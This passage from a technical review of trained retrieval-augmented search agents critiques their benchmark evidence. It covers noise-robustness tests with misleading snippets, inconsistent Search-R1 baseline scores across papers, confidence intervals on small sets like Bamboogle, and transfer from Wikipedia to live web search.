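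*Harness-Search* reports a score of 27.1% on BrowseComp-Plus for Harness-1, but that figure comes from the untrained gpt-oss-20b in Harness-1's harness. Jiang and colleagues report 58.4% for the trained Harness-1, on fewer questions and with a limit of 30 documents instead of 60. So Harness-Search reached about the same level without training, and fine-tuning on 1,132 responses from GPT-5.5 raised its score to 65.1%. The paper says this fine-tuned version beats the trained Harness-1 on every measure, but its tables don't support that claim because they include only the untrained one.

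The extra structure does not make up for a weak model. With Qwen3-8B in all three roles, Harness-Search scored 17.7% EM on MuSiQue and 37.0% on 2WikiMultihopQA, while the trained 7B Search-R1 agent scored 21.2% and 49.6%. With gpt-oss-20b, Harness-Search beat Search-R1 on MuSiQue, at 24.0%, but still trailed it on 2WikiMultihopQA, at 45.9%. Harness-Search also used about 260,000 tokens per question on the retrieval benchmark, compared with 35,000 for a 32B Search-R1 agent.

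## How far the reported gains show robustness to noise

Most of the methods described so far raised accuracy with an ordinary search engine, and their designers often present that gain as robustness to noise. Ordinary engines return distractors, so an agent that handles them better should be more accurate. But accuracy can also rise because the agent has learned the output format, writes better queries, searches more or guesses better from memory. A smaller loss of accuracy when researchers add noise and change nothing else is stronger evidence of robustness.

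On MuSiQue, RAG-RL's min-max schedule gave a higher score with distractors than constant maximum noise, but also a larger drop from the clean score. Comparisons also depend on whether the drop is measured in points or as a share of the clean score. The untrained model lost fewer points than the min-max model but a larger share of its clean score, 37% compared with 27% for min-max and 25% for constant noise. A model with a higher clean score has more points to lose, so a fair test needs models that start from the same clean score.

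In *HyperEyes*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) built such a test for an agent that searches with images as well as text. The table sorts HyperEyes and the earlier methods by the evidence their papers report.

| Evidence | Methods |
|---|---|
| Accuracy with ordinary search results | ReSearch, ZeroSearch, AutoRefine, R-Search, OThink-SRR1, D2Plan, QREF, StepSearch, contribution weighting, citation-aware rubrics, evidence-coverage credit, SIGHT, erasable reinforcement learning, WebSeer, Agentic-R, WebFilter, DetouR, Harness-1, Harness-Search |
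| Accuracy after training on some false documents | SOAR |
| Accuracy with noise added at test time | RAG-RL and RARE (distractors in the supplied text), NoisyAgent (vague users and faulty tools), RE-Searcher (one changed word in the first query), HyperEyes (misleading snippets in the last search) |

In the last row, only RE-Searcher is a search agent that was trained with reinforcement learning and ran its own searches during the test. RAG-RL and RARE supplied the model with documents, NoisyAgent's tasks did not involve search, and Li and colleagues tested a version of HyperEyes that had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning. SOAR's test corrupts the training data, so it measures how well training works despite noise.

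### Adding misleading snippets to successful searches

HyperEyes can send several searches in one step, and its designers wanted to know whether its training also helped it to ignore misleading results. Their test has four steps:

1. Kimi K2.5 answered questions by searching, and Li and colleagues kept successful runs.
2. They gave each run to two models: Qwen3-VL-235B, an open model that reads images and text, and the same model after supervised training on about 30,000 example runs. They kept the 48 questions that both models answered correctly from these runs, so both started at 100%.
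3. Gemini 3.0 Flash turned the last query of each run into ten queries on the same subject that would mislead the model. If the last query was "river through Prague", a misleading one might be "river through Brno". Google's top three snippets for each formed a pool of distractors.
4. They mixed between one and ten of these snippets into the results of the last search, shuffled the results ten times, and averaged the accuracy.

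| Snippets added | Before training | After supervised training | Gap, in questions out of 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.0% | 92.7% | 1.8 |
| 3 | 89.0% | 93.1% | 2.0 |
| 5 | 89.6% | 91.5% | 0.9 |
| 7 | 87.3% | 93.1% | 2.8 |
| 10 | 88.3% | 90.6% | 1.1 |

The trained model lost less at every level, but the gap was always less than three questions. The five rows use the same questions and draw on the same pools of snippets, so they don't confirm the result independently. The ten shuffles reduce the effect of ordering but add no new questions.

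The loss hardly grows with the number of snippets: the untrained model lost 11.0 points with one snippet and 11.7 with ten. This could be the steep early drop that Gao and colleagues found with hard distractors. It could also come partly from how Li and colleagues selected questions. They kept only those that both models had answered correctly, and some of those answers may have been lucky. Reshuffling the original results without adding snippets would show how many answers turn wrong anyway, but the paper reports no such control.

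The test covers only reading at the last hop. Another model wrote all the queries, so the result does not show whether HyperEyes would recover from a distractor at the first hop, where the Kafka agent goes wrong. Li and colleagues also credit their reinforcement learning stage with making the agent robust to noisy results and cite this test as support, but they ran it on the model from before that stage.

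### Different scores for the same baseline

Papers that report only ordinary accuracy usually measure their gain against Search-R1, whose score depends on who reports it. These are the averages over the seven usual test sets for agents built on Qwen2.5-3B:

| Reported for | Starting model | Setup | Average EM |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Searcher | Base | Original Search-R1, full test sets | 30.3% |
| RE-Searcher | Instruction-tuned | Original Search-R1, full test sets | 32.5% |
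| SIGHT | Instruction-tuned | 3,197 sampled questions | 32.4% |
| SOAR | Base | Later version with a format reward, full test sets | 37.2% |
| SOAR | Instruction-tuned | Later version with a format reward, full test sets | 32.5% |
| ZeroSearch | Base | F1 reward, Google results, small samples | 32.8% |
| ZeroSearch | Instruction-tuned | F1 reward, Google results, small samples | 28.1% |

The nine-point range is wider than most leads that papers claim over Search-R1. The three instruction-tuned agents that averaged about 32.5% differed on individual datasets, scoring 34.1%, 25.0% and 35.0% on Natural Questions and 26.4%, 33.6% and 22.8% on Bamboogle.

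The choice of baseline can make a method look much better. SOAR's 3B agent scored 41.4%, which is 11.1 points above the original base version of Search-R1 but 4.2 points above the stronger version that the SOAR paper uses as its baseline. RE-Searcher's lead of 8.0 points over the instruction-tuned Search-R1 would be 3.3 points over that stronger version.

Retraining another group's method can also lower its score. Shi and colleagues reported an average of 40.5% for AutoRefine's 3B base model, but SOAR's designers got 38.6% when they retrained it from the public code. SOAR leads AutoRefine by 2.8 points using the retrained score and by 0.9 using the published one. The difference doesn't necessarily mean that either group made a mistake, since the original developers had more reason to tune their own method.

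Scores copied from another paper may come from a different test setup. Fu and colleagues list ZeroSearch's results beside those of agents that searched a local copy of Wikipedia, but ZeroSearch's figures match those that Sun and colleagues obtained using Google, with five results per query and smaller samples.

To compare HyperEyes with other agents, Li and colleagues took accuracy scores from the original papers where they could and ran the public models themselves for the rest. The developers of VDR, the strongest open competitor of similar size, had released only an 8B version of their 30B agent, so VDR's number of search rounds and its score on a benchmark that Li and colleagues built probably come from the smaller model. That benchmark accounts for 43% of HyperEyes' 9.9-point lead over VDR, and without it the lead is 6.7 points. The agents also used different tools, with some getting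 summaries of whole web pages and others only snippets.

### What a small test set can show

*SIGHT* reports 40.0% on Bamboogle for its 3B agent and 34.4% for ARPO's. With 125 questions, this is 50 correct answers against 43. The standard error of the difference between two accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$, each measured on $n$ questions, is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.400 \times 0.600}{125} + \frac{0.344 \times 0.656}{125}} = 0.061$$

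The lead of 5.6 points has a 95% confidence interval of −6.4 to 17.6 points (1.96 standard errors, or 12.0 points, either way), so ARPO could be the better agent. Two equally good agents would differ by at least 5.6 points about 36% of the time. With the same lead, the test would need about 570 questions for the interval to exclude zero.

This formula treats the two agents as if they had answered different questions. They answered the same ones, and a paired calculation can be more precise. If $b$ is the number of questions that only the first agent got right and $c$ the number that only the second did, then

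$$\text{lead} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

For SIGHT and ARPO, $b-c$ is 7, but the paper does not report $b$ and $c$ separately. The interval excludes zero only if the agents disagreed on at most 13 questions, for example $b=10$ and $c=3$. That is unlikely, because when Fu and colleagues ran one Search-R1 agent twice, exactly one run was right on about 12% of questions, which would be 15 out of 125. Two different agents should disagree more often than two runs of the same one.

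The standard error of an average over seven test sets is one seventh of the square root of the sum of the sets' squared standard errors. The table shows the results of the unpaired formula for several leads, all for 3B agents unless marked otherwise.

| Comparison | Lead, points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SIGHT over ARPO, Bamboogle | 5.6 | −6.4 to 17.6 |
| SIGHT over ARPO, average | 1.3 | −1.3 to 3.9 |
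| SIGHT over Search-R1, average | 4.9 | 2.3 to 7.5 |
| SOAR over Search-R1, average | 4.2 | 2.5 to 5.9 |
| ZeroSearch over Search-R1, average, 7B | 1.4 | −1.6 to 4.4 |
| HyperEyes over its untrained model, one snippet, 235B | 3.7 | −7.8 to 15.2 |

The HyperEyes interval is the widest possible because it assumes that each question had the same result in all ten shuffles. The other intervals are probably somewhat too wide as well because they don't account for the pairing, but they also leave out the variation between training runs, which would widen them.

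Bamboogle causes much of the uncertainty in these averages. It accounts for 4% of SIGHT's test questions but 42% of the variance in SIGHT's lead over ARPO. In SOAR's tests, which use the full sets, it accounts for 0.2% of the questions but about 89% of the variance. Counting every question equally would remove most of this problem. It would also reduce SIGHT's lead from 1.3 points to 0.8, or 25 more correct answers out of 3,197 questions.

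ZeroSearch's Bamboogle scores come from an even smaller test. Sun and colleagues report scores of 12.50% and 13.89% for two trained models. The first score requires a number of questions divisible by 8 and the second a number divisible by 36, so a test of at most 125 questions must have had 72. All the other Bamboogle scores for trained models are also multiples of 1/72. The scores of the prompt-only baselines, such as 14.40% and 30.40%, are multiples of 1/125 and mostly impossible with 72 questions. The trained models and these baselines therefore seem to have answered different numbers of questions, which makes their Bamboogle scores hard to compare. Among the trained 7B base models, ZeroSearch leads Search-R1 on this set by 33.33% to 30.56%, or 24 correct answers to 22.

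Repeating the training shows whether the method gives the same result. Li and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning stage of their 30B agent with three random seeds and got averages of 63.7%, 64.0% and 64.1%. The similar scores are reassuring, although all three runs started from the same supervised model and were tested on the same questions. Results may vary more between runs for a 3B agent that has to learn the search format from scratch.

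Researchers who have the individual answers can avoid these formulas by using a paired bootstrap. They draw as many questions as the original test had, at random and with replacement, compute the difference between the agents, and repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval. Liu and Zhu resampled the 830 questions of BrowseComp-Plus in this way 10,000 times to get an interval for the correlation between an agent's accuracy and the share of the evidence it found. The correlation was 0.99, with an interval from 0.96 to 1.00. The draws varied the questions but kept the same six agents, so the narrow interval does not show that a seventh agent would fit the pattern.

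### From small agents on Wikipedia to larger ones on the web

Most of the trained agents have 3 or 7 billion parameters, search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and stop after a few queries. Wikipedia contains many distractors, but they are mostly true statements about something else. The web adds outdated pages, duplicate pages and deliberate falsehoods. The SOAR paper acknowledges that its static, high-quality source does not capture this noise, and leaves malicious misinformation to later work.

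SOAR's 7B agent, which had trained on Wikipedia, was also tested with a live search engine on WebWalkerQA, a set of questions about information spread across websites. It got 25.2% right, compared with 21.1% for Search-R1. SOAR's advantage carried over to live search, but both agents got most of the questions wrong.

A method's advantage usually shrinks as the model grows. The table shows each method's lead, in EM points, over an agent trained mainly on outcomes.

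| Method | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Erasable reinforcement learning (multi-hop sets only) | 16.3 | 9.3 |
| RE-Searcher | 8.0 | 1.8 |
| SIGHT | 4.9 | 2.6 |
| SOAR | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| ZeroSearch | 1.7 | 1.4 |

A likely reason is that part of the training teaches small models things that larger ones already do, such as keeping to the format or searching again after a bad result. The smaller model also gained more in HyperEyes, where reinforcement learning with the efficiency reward added 3.9 points to the 30B model and 2.5 to the 235B model. But the citation-aware rubrics of Zhang and colleagues raised BrowseComp scores more for a 30B model (5.9 points) than for a 4B one (2.8), and WebSeer's training helped only its larger models.

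Liu and Zhu offer the most direct evidence on moving large agents from a fixed collection to the web. They reran four of their six agents on 200 BrowseComp questions with a commercial search service.

| Agent | Fixed collection (830 questions) | Open web (200 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1% | 64.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6% | 61.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 55.2% | 30.5% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2% | 42.5% |

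Their main findings held up. Accuracy again correlated strongly with how much of the necessary evidence an agent found (0.99) and only weakly with the number of calls it made (0.12), and search snippets again filled most of the context. These correlations are only suggestive because they come from four agents. A language model also had to judge which evidence was sufficient, since nobody has labelled the relevant pages on the open web.

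The ranking partly changed on the web. On the fixed collection, Qwen3.5 led Tongyi DeepResearch by 3.0 points, within the 4.8-point margin of error. On the web it trailed by 12.0 points, with an interval from about 3 to 21. Two agents can therefore score similarly on a fixed collection but differ greatly on the web, even when the questions come from the same source.

The kind of noise that matters may depend more on the questions than on the model. In the open-web test, 68–88% of the wrong answers came from runs in which the agent never gathered enough evidence. BrowseComp questions give only obscure clues to the answer, so the hard part is finding the right page. In the live-search test by Hu and colleagues, most failures were reading errors, and the hard part of the questions was choosing between pages with old and new answers. A filter or an extract step should help more with choosing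 between pages, and better queries should help more with finding them.

Training with an outcome reward can also make agents search more or less, depending on the setup. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, agents trained this way made fewer and fewer tool calls. When Li and colleagues trained their 30B model with an outcome reward, its search rounds rose from 2.9 to 6.9 per question, but its average accuracy stayed about the same (58.8% before and 58.3% after). Accuracy rose by about five points on each of the two hardest existing benchmarks and fell on the other four. The longer searches may have helped where evidence was hard to find and brought in distractors where it was not.
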